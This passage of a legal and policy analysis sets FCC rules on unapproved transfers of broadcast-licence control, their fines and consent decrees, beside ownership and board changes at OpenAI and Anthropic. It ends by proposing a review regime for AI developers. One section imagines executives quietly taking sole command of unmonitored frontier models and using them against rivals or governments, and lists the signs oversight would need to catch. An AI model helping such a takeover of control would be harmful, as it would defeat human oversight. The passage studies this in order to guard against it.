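| Mississippi AM station | One of three owners bought out the others | More than ten years from the purchase to the settlement | $1,000, which also covered other breaches |
| Mountain Lakes, Arkansas and Missouri | Control passed on the deaths of two owners, in 2020 and 2021 | Four years after the first death and two and a half after the second | $8,000 |

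The Mississippi station paid the least, although it had hidden the change the longest and had made a false certification. The size of the payment evidently depends on more than how serious the conduct was, and the FCC may have considered what a small AM station could afford.

In 2025 a low-power Catholic station in North Carolina agreed to pay $2,000 after its owners effectively gave control to another organisation (Foretek, 2025, *FCC Dings NC FM Station For Unapproved Transfer Of Control*). Larger companies have paid more. The FCC's web page of older settlements, *Broadcast Unauthorized Assignment/Transfer of Control of Licenses*, lists $127,000 from the casino company Caesars and $35,000 from Atrium Hospitality.

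These sums are small compared with the deals. Toscano paid $1,987,500 for the right to collect the El Paso debt, and the base fine of $8,000 is 0.4 percent of that. For a deal the size of Metromedia's $1.5 billion buy-out, it would be about 0.0005 percent. If a buyer took over a station that earns its owner $20,000 a month without waiting for the FCC, he would earn back the $8,000 in 12 days. A buyer who thought only about the fine would often make more money by breaking the rule.

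### Fines after *FCC v. AT&T*

A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made fines an even weaker threat, although the FCC won the case. In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint between $12 million and $80 million each over their handling of customers' location data. The carriers paid and then appealed. They argued that the FCC had violated their Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped the securities regulator from imposing fines for fraud in its own hearings. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and two others ruled for the FCC.

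The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure for fines by eight votes to one, for reasons set out in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The FCC cannot collect its fines directly, for example from a person's wages, as the securities regulator could. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and the jury decides the facts without deferring to the FCC. The company owes nothing until the government wins, and it pays no interest or penalty for waiting. Section 504(c) of the Act also bars the FCC from holding the unpaid fine against the company in its other proceedings.

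Justice Thomas agreed with this reading of the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have returned the carriers' money. He thought they had paid in good faith, believing they had to.

The FCC can therefore still issue fines, but the government can collect one only if the company chooses to pay or a jury rules against it. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. It also notes that the Justice Department might decline to bring some cases, because it has its own priorities and limited resources. The $612,395 fine proposed against Nexstar might justify a trial, but a jury trial over an $8,000 fine would cost the government far more than it could collect.

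A consent decree avoids this difficulty. In its decree, Courier agreed that its payment would become a debt to the government once it signed, and gave up its right to a fresh trial if the government had to sue to enforce the decree. The FCC therefore has good reason to prefer such settlements, but licensees need an incentive to sign them.

### Why licensees settle

Courier had a reason to pay because FCC staff had stopped processing its applications, so Mary Ellen Jones could neither get her ownership approved nor sell the station. Staff granted the transfer on 4 August 2026, the day they adopted the decree, according to the FCC's *Public Notice* (2026). Paying $8,000 made far more sense than leaving the sale on hold and hoping the Justice Department would never sue.

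A company called SDK paid more because it had more to lose. *A Consent Decree, And Big Check, Resolves FM Translator Rule Flubs* (Jacobson, 2026) reported that SDK was buying two FM translators and that its $50,000 payment cleared the way for the FCC to renew their licences. The FCC settled several matters at once, including foreign ownership and the use of unauthorised equipment, so the payment does not show how much an unapproved transfer alone would cost.

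Section 504(c) bars the FCC from using an unpaid fine against a licensee. But when a licence comes up for renewal, section 309(k) requires the agency to consider whether the licensee has committed serious violations, so it could probably still look at the conduct behind the fine.

### When the licence itself is at stake

FCC staff may not negotiate a consent decree over a party's basic statutory qualifications to hold a licence. In Courier's case they found no substantial question about the company's qualifications, so they could settle. In the El Paso case they did find a substantial question, partly because the cousins' account kept changing. The cousins first said that Pro Radio had programmed the stations since November 2021. They changed the date to December 2022 after the staff pointed out that the company did not exist until August 2022.

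In January 2026 the staff sent the case to a hearing on whether to revoke the three licences. Rygaard and the licensee gave up their right to the hearing and asked for a consent decree, but the FCC's Enforcement Bureau argued that the rules forbid one. In June a lawyer in the FCC's Office of General Counsel left that question, and the fate of the licences, to the commissioners (*In the Matter of 97.5 Licensee TX, LLC*, 2026). The cousins could now lose the stations over an arrangement that might have cost $8,000 if they had disclosed it.

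Bridge News faces a different threat to its licences because FCC staff ordered the company on 27 April 2026 to apply within 30 days to renew all of them, although none was due to expire before December 2028 (*In the Matter of Bridge News, LLC*, 2026). The FCC then invited petitions to deny the 83 applications (FCC, 2026). Bridge News has to defend all its licences at once, which Pillsbury's lawyers warn is expensive even if the FCC renews them.

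In its petition, Bridge News called the order "draconian" and said it would have accepted a fine. It argued that the FCC had never required a broadcaster to renew early and that the agency routinely settles cases of unapproved control. These claims are self-interested, but the order does little to rebut them because it barely explains why a renewal was essential to the investigation. The day after the order, the FCC also required ABC to renew its licences early. Pillsbury's lawyers report that many people suspected the agency of acting against Bridge News first so that ABC could not call the step unprecedented. If that suspicion is right, the severity of the sanction had little to do with what Bridge News had done.

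The threat to the licence makes licensees comply more than the fine does. A licensee needs the FCC's approval to sell, expand or renew, and the FCC can withhold approval until the licensee explains who controls it. Outright revocation matters less from day to day, because the FCC seems to keep it for licensees whose honesty it doubts.

This pressure has little effect on owners who don't know the rule. Many of the cases involve families who passed on or inherited shares, and they would probably have filed on time if somebody had told them to. The pressure is also weak while a licensee needs nothing from the FCC, which may be why the Mississippi station's owner could wait so long.

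The threat of severe punishment can also discourage disclosure. Bridge News reported its error within days of learning about it, and two years later it had to defend every licence it held. A lawyer today would still tell a client to report a similar mistake, because the next sale or renewal is likely to expose it. But a client with no sale planned and six years left on its licence might wait.

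## Applying the FCC's tests to control shifts at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not need an FCC licence to train models, so the FCC had no say in the changes of control they have gone through since 2023. If each had held a broadcast licence, and the FCC had approved whoever controlled the company before each change, some of these changes would have needed a full public review, others only a brief filing, and others neither.

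### A chief executive loses his job and gets it back

In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. The board's six members were Sam Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman (the president), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and took him off the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned.

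Under Storer, dismissing a chief executive does not transfer control. Altman's and Brockman's departures from the board have to be considered separately, because the FCC counts each director of a nonprofit as an owner. They had held two of the six votes. The four remaining directors would already have passed review and now held every vote, so OpenAI would not have needed to apply.

That answer is less certain if the count starts earlier. OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors, and three of them left before the autumn. If the FCC had last approved the board of nine, five of them would have left within a year, and the one-year cutoff that lawyers use would suggest filing the long form. The case for filing would still be weak, because nobody new had joined. Family Stations had a similar problem.

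Altman might have argued that he had been in actual control all along, so that his removal handed control to the four directors. The dismissal itself is evidence against this. Unlike Kluge, Altman had no block of votes, and the board could remove him. But over the next five days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them, and the directors gave way. An executive whom the board cannot dismiss without losing the company has something close to the power to dominate the company's affairs. Still, the FCC's cases on actual control depend on votes, contracts, money and management, and it is hard to see which of these would cover the threat of a mass resignation.

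### Most of the board goes too

On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board of three. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the remaining seat.

The share of votes held by approved directors fell from 100 percent to 33 percent in less than a week, which would require the long form. OpenAI could not have used Storer's argument that the voters could reverse the change, because its directors chose their own successors and it had no members or shareholders to vote them out. Commissioner Pai's more lenient test would also have led to a full review, because he wanted one for boards that changed after a battle for control.

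Under section 310(d), Taylor and Summers would have had to wait for consent before taking their seats, and the FCC could not have given it until 30 days after public notice. Until then, directors whom nine-tenths of the staff had rejected would have kept running the company, and many of the researchers might have left. OpenAI would have done best to ask for temporary authority under section 309(f), the provision the FCC used for the Multimedia trustee. That provision requires extraordinary circumstances, and a company about to lose most of its workforce has a much stronger claim to them than Multimedia had.

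A slightly different settlement would have avoided review. If the four directors had reinstated Altman as chief executive and added Taylor, Summers and one other person to the board, approved directors would still have held four of the seven votes, and OpenAI would not have had to apply.

In March 2024 Altman rejoined OpenAI's board along with three new directors, bringing it to seven. If the FCC had approved the earlier board of three, its members would now have held three of the seven seats, or 43 percent, and OpenAI would have needed to file a second long-form application within four months of the first. The commissioners counted this way in La Casa Dominicana, where the board doubled in size.

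### OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the board and a quarter of the shares

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the commercial business through a management company it wholly owned. Investors had a claim to profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, the business became OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) retained control, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent immediately afterwards. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors.

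Microsoft was the largest shareholder, with 27 percent, and nobody had a majority. If shareholders elected the board and the other holders were small, a stake that size would make Microsoft a candidate for de facto control, as Kluge was with 26 percent. But the Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, so Microsoft has a large financial interest without comparable power. The nonprofit had the same power over the board and senior executives before and after October 2025, so the FCC would probably have treated the restructuring as pro forma and accepted the short form.

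Judge Wald would have objected that the statute also covers a substantial change in *ownership*. Her objection is hard to apply here because nobody can say what fraction of the business the nonprofit owned before the restructuring. Modest profits would have gone almost entirely to investors, while most of an enormous profit would have gone to the nonprofit. The restructuring replaced that uncertain claim with a fixed share. If the old claim was worth more than half the company, most of the ownership changed hands, and on Wald's reading OpenAI would have needed the long form.

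The FCC would also want to know whether the Foundation uses its power. SJI lost its case even though it had a majority on La Star's management committee. If the same people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, the company has no separate supervisor. A sceptical examiner would then ask for minutes showing that the Foundation had met to discuss its own business and made decisions that the executives had not already settled.

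The Foundation's share of the equity can keep shrinking without affecting that analysis. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so new investors bought about 14 percent of the company. A 26 percent holder that did not take part would have ended up with about 22 percent. The Foundation would not need to file anything as long as it could still appoint the directors.

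A share listing could change that. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has since said that the company will not list until it can make confident safety claims about its models (Mint, *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*). Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders cannot check its present voting terms in detail. If a listing ended the Foundation's right to appoint directors, the FCC would treat that as a transfer of control even if the Foundation sold no shares.

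### Anthropic's trust reaches four seats of seven

Anthropic, which is also a PBC, gave an outside trust a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust was to elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board picked the original trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

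The trust got its majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). Before that, the board had six members, according to the list Anthropic published when it announced the previous appointment. The trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so unless somebody left when Narasimhan joined, it had chosen three of the six.

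On 14 April, the trust's directors went from being able to deadlock the board to being able to outvote everyone else on it, although no shares changed hands. If the FCC applied the broadcast rule on negative and affirmative control to board seats, Anthropic would have had to seek approval twice, once for each kind of control.

The trust clearly meets one of the three tests that ClearComm had to pass, because it appoints more than half the board. It meets the second indirectly, since its directors can appoint and dismiss senior executives. It does not meet the third, which is playing an integral part in major management decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The FCC would probably still find a transfer of control, because a new party could now decide who runs the company.

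The FCC would probably also call the change substantial. Anthropic's stockholders cannot undo it as easily as Storer's could have, because changing the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement takes a supermajority, which gets larger as the trust's power grows. The long form therefore seems right even though the directors joined one at a time, because a single outside body chose them. That body is much like the donor who fills a community station's board, except that Anthropic announced the plan three years in advance.

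That notice raises the question of when a review should happen. Investors accepted the arrangement in 2023, and a review in April 2026 would have come after they had committed billions of dollars relying on it. But the FCC normally waits until somebody acquires control, and it counted TLD's unused option early only because of special rules for smaller companies. Under the normal approach, Anthropic would have applied for approval shortly before Narasimhan took his seat.

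The trust's own membership changes too. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four of the five seats were occupied in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only original trustee left. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. If the FCC had last approved the trustees in May 2026, it would have approved at most two of the current four, so at least half the votes would have changed hands in about five months. Lawyers who follow the one-year line would advise filing the long form. Nothing suggests a struggle for control, so the trust would be in the same position as KBOO.

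### One share with half the votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The first confidential draft of its prospectus gave the founders no special share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's commentary. A later draft added a Class F share, which belongs to Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. It pays nothing, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new stock. Any four founders can direct its votes, as Wise explained in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If no four can agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

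The founders' holdings were much smaller. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed roughly 1.7 billion shares, including some options, for the seven of them. The offering price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, which implies some 13 billion shares, so the founders owned about an eighth of it. They had no extra voting power before this, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

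As a group, the founders went from well below half the votes to a majority, which any version of the 50 percent test would catch. They could not rely on Metromedia, because they ran the company under a board whose majority the trust had chosen since April, so they would have had to file the long form.

The listing itself would not have needed FCC approval. The public paid $81.3 billion for about 980 million Class A shares, but Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the votes in total. In deciding whether control had changed, the FCC would have been concerned with the issue of one share, with no economic value, immediately before the sale.

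Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If all of them did so, they would together own less than 3 percent of the company but still hold 50.1 percent of the votes. A broadcaster's founder who sells down to 3 percent ordinarily loses control and has to apply for FCC approval. Under the same rules, Anthropic's founders would not have to apply, because they would keep control.

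It is harder to say who controls Anthropic now, because the two special shares decide different things.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust |
| The other three directors | The founders, with 50.1 percent of the votes |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board, where the trust's four directors have a majority |
| A merger or a change to the charter | The board and the shareholders must both agree, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block it |

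Commentators disagree about what makes Anthropic a "controlled company", a Nasdaq term for a company exempt from some governance rules. The Legal 500's columnist links that status to the founders' share, while The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report, attributes it to the trust's power over the board.

By the FCC's standards the founders have de jure control, since they hold a majority of the votes. The trust has a good claim to de facto control, because it can replace the directors who supervise the founders. The agency could decide between them only by working out who would prevail in a dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust keeps its power only as long as the employees, who work for the founders,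 don't side with them against it, and the FCC might well decide that the founders have ultimate control. But four directors can dismiss any founder. If a founder who loses the job also loses the vote in Founder LLC, the trust's directors could change the makeup of the group that holds the majority of votes.

The founders' power can also become more concentrated even if no shares change hands. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the Class F share lasts until there have been fewer than three continuing founders for 90 days. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could apparently direct a majority of the votes. The FCC would have approved both of them, but only as members of a group of seven. Since nobody new had joined, it would probably accept the short form, even though two people could now exercise power that had previously required four.

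When the share lapses, the founders lose control and the trust keeps its seats. The broadcast rule covers losses of control as well as gains, so Anthropic would need consent. If a founder's death caused the lapse, the short form for involuntary transfers would probably be enough. After the lapse, according to The Standard, the directors would serve three-year terms in three groups. A later proxy contest for the shareholders' seats would therefore lack Storer's advantage of a board that shareholders can replace within a year.

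### Investors and suppliers who can refuse

Anthropic's chip and computing suppliers are also among its owners and lenders. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the listing. The Legal 500's columnist found note purchase agreements for $30 billion from Google and $42 billion from Broadcom. FCC staff would consider these roles together, as they did with TLD's.

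The shares alone would not concern the FCC much. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Delaware law requires them mainly for changes that would harm the class's rights, and a veto of that sort protects an investment.

Contracts could matter more. Suppose a chip supplier lends a developer $30 billion, and the loan agreement lets it approve the developer's annual plan for computing capacity. Training a large model requires that capacity, so a supplier that can reject the plan can influence which models the developer builds and when. The developer's board might then want to delay a model for six months of safety tests. If the agreement let the board change the plan only for "commercially reasonable reasons", as NewComm's original contract did, the board might have to persuade the supplier that the delay made commercial sense. FCC staff would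 probably object to this clause too.

The threshold for a veto over spending has to match the size of the business. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to the Tech Portal. Those 12-month payments average about $190 million a day. A veto over contracts above $1 billion, meant to prevent a reckless purchase, could therefore reach ordinary spending, because $1 billion is about five days of payments. A $200 billion threshold would catch only exceptional commitments.

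The FCC would also ask whether the terms could force a sale or a refinancing. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough for nearly two years at that rate, so a lender could not easily force either one soon. But its total commitments are almost seven times its cash, and it will depend on future revenue and investors to meet them. A developer with the same contracts and little cash would be much closer to the position of Ms Adams when Mr Brown makes her buy back his shares.

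Renting computers from a supplier does not by itself transfer control, for much the same reasons that led the FCC to drop the Intermountain factors for spectrum leases. A supplier has an ordinary commercial right if it can cut off a customer for not paying, but it has a say in the developer's main business if it can inspect each training run and refuse the ones it dislikes.

### A founder goes from 26 percent to a majority

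Suppose Ms Adams had founded an AI developer instead of a broadcaster. She has 26 of its 100 votes, and no one else has five or more. She has run the company for ten years and proposed every director elected in that time. She now buys 30 more votes from the public, bringing her total to 56.

Under Metromedia, she could use the short form if the FCC had approved her as the person in control when she had 26 votes. Otherwise she would need the long form.

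Judge Wald objected that when the person in charge buys a majority, the other shareholders lose the power to replace them. That objection is stronger for AI developers than it was for Metromedia. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman, at least for a few days, because he had no majority with which to replace the directors. The FCC could also tell Metromedia's critics to wait for a licence renewal, but critics of a developer without a licence would have no renewal to wait for.

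A founder with a majority can also take steps to keep it without transferring any votes. On 21 October 2026 Meta, which trains its own large AI models, announced a two-for-one split in which shareholders receive new stock with no votes. Mark Zuckerberg, who has a majority of Meta's votes, will be able to sell the new shares and keep all his votes. According to the Legal 500's columnist, the plan preserves his control, and a shareholder has challenged it in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The FCC would require no application, because the split leaves his majority unchanged. But without the split he might one day have had to choose between selling shares and staying in control, and a sale that ended his majority would have needed consent.

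### A few executives take command of the models

In all these cases, votes, board seats or contractual rights moved. Power over a developer's most capable models can shift without any of them.

Suppose a developer has nine directors and thousands of small shareholders. The chief executive and the heads of research, security and safety must all agree before anyone starts a large training run, releases a model or uses the strongest unreleased model without monitoring. Over six months the chief executive changes the procedures so that the heads of security and safety keep their titles but lose their right to refuse. The chief executive, the head of research and a new deputy can now each authorise any of these decisions alone, and only they can give other people access to the strongest model. The board receives a quarterly summary and approves the reorganisation without discussing it.

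The FCC would not require an application. All six Intermountain questions are about the licensee, and the answer to each is yes because the three executives work for it. The questions can reveal an outsider like USCC, but they do not compare one group of insiders with another. Under Storer, a company decides for itself who its officers are and what they do. The test for the long form compares who holds the votes before and after, and here the same people hold them.

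Even Quello's broader view of control would not cover the change, because under that view management controlled this developer both before and after the reorganisation.

The FCC's question about who sets basic policy comes closest to a useful test. An investigator could ask the developer for board minutes, like those the public broadcaster had in the 1981 case, showing that the directors decided which models to train and who could use them. Without such minutes, the board would look as passive as SJI. But SJI had let a different company decide for it, whereas most boards delegate many decisions to their own chief executive.

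Command over models, meaning the power to decide what the strongest models learn to do, who may use them and for what, still differs from an executive's usual authority. Three executives who wanted to turn a television network into a propaganda outlet would need presenters, engineers and sales staff, and some of those people would refuse or talk to the press. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision by threatening to leave, and staff at another company could stop an executive the same way. Staff become less able to do this as models take over their work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting "closing the loop", in which AI systems help build their successors, at the core of its business plan. The more any developer relies on AI systems in this way, the fewer people have to agree before a decision takes effect. Whoever commands the models could then use them against rivals,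 critics or a government with little risk that a colleague would object.

The directors would still have the legal power to dismiss all three executives, but they would first have to find out what had happened, and somebody would then have to shut the executives out of the company's systems. That might take a while if only the three could change who has access. Anthropic's trust has less direct power over executives, because it can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. Under the 2023 terms, the trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Anthropic's account did not list them, so it is unclear whether a change in who may use a model would count. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. They would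 be well placed to notice such a change if they see the access records themselves rather than relying on the executives' summaries.

Someone looking for a shift in command would need facts that the FCC does not collect:

- who can start, change or stop a large training run, and how many people must agree;
- who can release a model or hold it back;
- who can use the strongest models inside the company, and whether anyone monitors that use;
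- who can take away another person's access, including that of the safety staff;
- who can alter the records of all this.

In the invented company, the number of people who must agree falls from four to one, and the number who can refuse a decision by the chief executive falls from three to none. These are large changes in control, and they would appear in the company's permissions and procedures long before they appeared in an ownership report. The FCC had good reason not to review such changes at broadcasters, because companies reorganise constantly and an agency that approved every new division of duties would end up running them.

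### How the FCC would probably classify each change

The table assumes that the FCC had approved whoever was in control beforehand, except where it states otherwise.

| Change | Who gained what | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Four directors are left with all the votes | No application | The board can replace officers, and nobody new joined |
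| OpenAI replaces most of its board, November 2023 | Newcomers get two seats of three | Long form, perhaps with temporary authority | Sudden change, with no members to reverse it |
| OpenAI enlarges its board, March 2024 | Altman and three newcomers get four seats of seven | Long form | Directors on the last approved board keep only 43 percent |
| OpenAI restructures, October 2025 | Investors get ordinary shares, and the Foundation still appoints the directors | Short form | Same controller; Wald's reading of "ownership" could require the long form |
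| Anthropic's trust gets its majority, April 2026 | The trust chooses four directors of seven | Long form | New controlling party, and stockholders need a supermajority to undo it |
| Anthropic issues the founders' share, November 2026 | Seven founders get 50.1 percent of the votes | Long form | The group passes half without earlier approved control |
| Anthropic lists its shares, November 2026 | The public buys Class A shares | No application | The buyers cannot outvote the founders |
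| Supplier can block a sale of the company or an issue of new shares | Protection for its investment | No application | The developer can run its business without the supplier's consent |
| Supplier can block the annual computing plan | A say in which models the developer builds | Remove the clause or file the long form | Negative control over the main business |
| Founder goes from 26 to 56 percent | Security against removal | Short form if the FCC had approved her working control, otherwise long form | Metromedia |
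| Meta issues shares without votes | Zuckerberg can sell shares and keep his majority | No application | No votes move |
| Three executives take command of the strongest models | Sole power over training, release and access | No application | No votes, seats or contracts move, and no outside party is involved |

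## What a similar rule for AI developers would need, and what it would risk

The FCC can enforce its rule on changes of control because the companies it covers cannot operate without a licence. US AI developers do not need a licence to train or sell a model, so a rule for them would have to give the government some other way to stop an unapproved change.

### Where the legal power could come from

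Congress could create a licence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would do so, though its main purpose is to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop certain advanced models, and could lose it for breaking the law. Congress could add a clause like section 310(d), barring anyone from taking control of an authorised company without the department's consent.

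With a licence, the government would at the start examine the people who control a developer. The FCC could let Kluge buy a majority of Metromedia on the short form because it already knew him, but no agency has examined the people who run today's AI developers. However, officials could threaten the licence at any time, even when control was not changing. The bill is also far from becoming law. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that it is gaining momentum as Democrats prepare to take over Congress, but the president is a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

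A registration duty is a much smaller step. The developer tells the government who owns it and updates the filing when that changes. Officials can penalise a late or false filing, but they cannot block the change in ownership.

The government could also put the rule into its contracts. An agency that buys AI services might require 30 days' notice of any change in control and reserve the right to cancel. This needs no new statute, so officials could start soon. But they could also write stricter terms for one company than for another, and a developer with enough private customers could turn down the work.

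Finally, Congress could require anyone planning certain changes of control at a large developer to notify a reviewer and wait before completing them. US merger law works this way. The parties to a large acquisition notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, and the government has to persuade a court if it wants to block the deal. Congress could also make a change completed too early legally void, so that the new directors' votes would not count, which would worry a buyer far more than an $8,000 fine.

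This last approach suits AI developers best because the government gains power over a company only when control of it is about to change. It works well for events with a date, such as a share purchase or a board election, but badly when power shifts gradually inside a company.

### What developers must already report

New York has the closest thing to a general requirement that AI developers disclose their owners. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded one must list only holders of 50 percent or more. Developers must file again every two years,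 or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially.

Many changes of control would not show up in these filings. OpenAI, which is still private, would have to list its Foundation and Microsoft, but that list would not change if the Foundation kept its shares and lost its right to appoint directors. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so Amazon and Google fall far below the threshold. Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a share that pays nothing, and it is unclear whether that counts as a 50 percent "interest". The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has no financial stake and would probably not appear.

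The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Over the next 12 months, Anthropic will pay its suppliers an average of about $365,000 every three minutes.

A similar rule would also need to define a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced a definition based on computing power with one based on revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it had sold anything.

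OpenAI has further duties because its parent is a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or gives up its sole right to appoint the directors. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. These terms do not let him veto the change, so if he objected he would have to go to court.

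The notice duty covers the nonprofit's decisions about the company but does not mention changes to the nonprofit's own board. The upheaval of November 2023 took place on that board, so a repeat might not require notice to California. Delaware's terms are broader but vaguer. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" among OpenAI's commitments but does not define "significant".

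The nonprofit has stronger powers than either state. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue new shares that give holders a vote on directors, to sell the business or to change its public mission. But the nonprofit's board can give up the special shares that carry these rights. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the company.

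President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee this work. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not address ownership or require them to report a change in control. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Anyone who took control of a developer could replace the directors on the committee.

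| Duty | Who has it | Does a change of control trigger it? | Can officials refuse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York registration, from 2027 | Developers with large revenues | Only if the reported owners change | No |
| California's terms | OpenAI | Yes, 21 days before the nonprofit consents | No, but the attorney general can sue |
| Delaware's terms | OpenAI | Yes, if the change in governance is "significant" | Not under the published terms |
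| White House accord | Six companies | No | No |

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for vetting new models. Newsday (2026) reported that under an executive order of 2 June, the government can examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release. A new model triggers the review, so a developer could change hands between releases without review under the order.

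### A design that could work

A workable rule would require a developer to get consent before completing a few kinds of change and to give notice of some others. Congress would need to name these changes in advance, because a general test of "actual control" like the FCC's would leave developers guessing whether each contract or board appointment needed consent.

| Event | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A person, or a group acting together, goes above half the votes or gains the power to choose most of the directors | Approval |
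| Newcomers take more than half the seats on the board within a year | Approval |
| A supplier, lender or investor gains a veto over the budget, the computing plan or the release of models | Approval |
| Most of the board changes more slowly | Notice |
| Whoever controls the developer loses control, and nobody else gains it | Notice |
| Fewer people have to agree before somebody trains, releases or gains access to the strongest models | Notice |

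Under a similar rule, Anthropic's trust would have needed approval to elect its fourth director, as would its founders for their special share and OpenAI for its new board of November 2023. The FCC's rules would not cover the three executives who quietly took command of the models, but this rule would at least require them to tell the reviewer and their own board. As at the FCC, reorganising duties or dismissing an executive should not need approval, and neither should removing a director.

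The filing would name everyone who gained power and state their citizenship, any adverse legal findings against them and their outside interests, the three things the FCC asked about Storer's nominees. A reviewer of AI developers should also ask who proposed each director, who pays or can dismiss them, whether they will be able to use or alter the strongest models themselves, and who could stop them. The answers to the first two questions would reveal a donor or supplier who was filling a board one seat at a time.

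The reviewer would have 30 days and could extend that once, to the 90 days Quello proposed for hostile bids. If the reviewer had not gone to court by then, the change could go ahead. In an emergency, new directors could start immediately, but until the review ended they could not sell the company or change who has access to its models. With this exception, OpenAI could have resolved its November 2023 crisis without leaving the old board in charge for a month.

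Congress should also limit the grounds for refusal. Three would cover most of the danger:

- the filing is false or leaves out somebody who gains control;
- the new controller acts for a foreign government, or has a conviction for fraud or another crime that the statute names;
- after the change, one person could train, release or use the strongest models with nobody able to refuse or to dismiss them.

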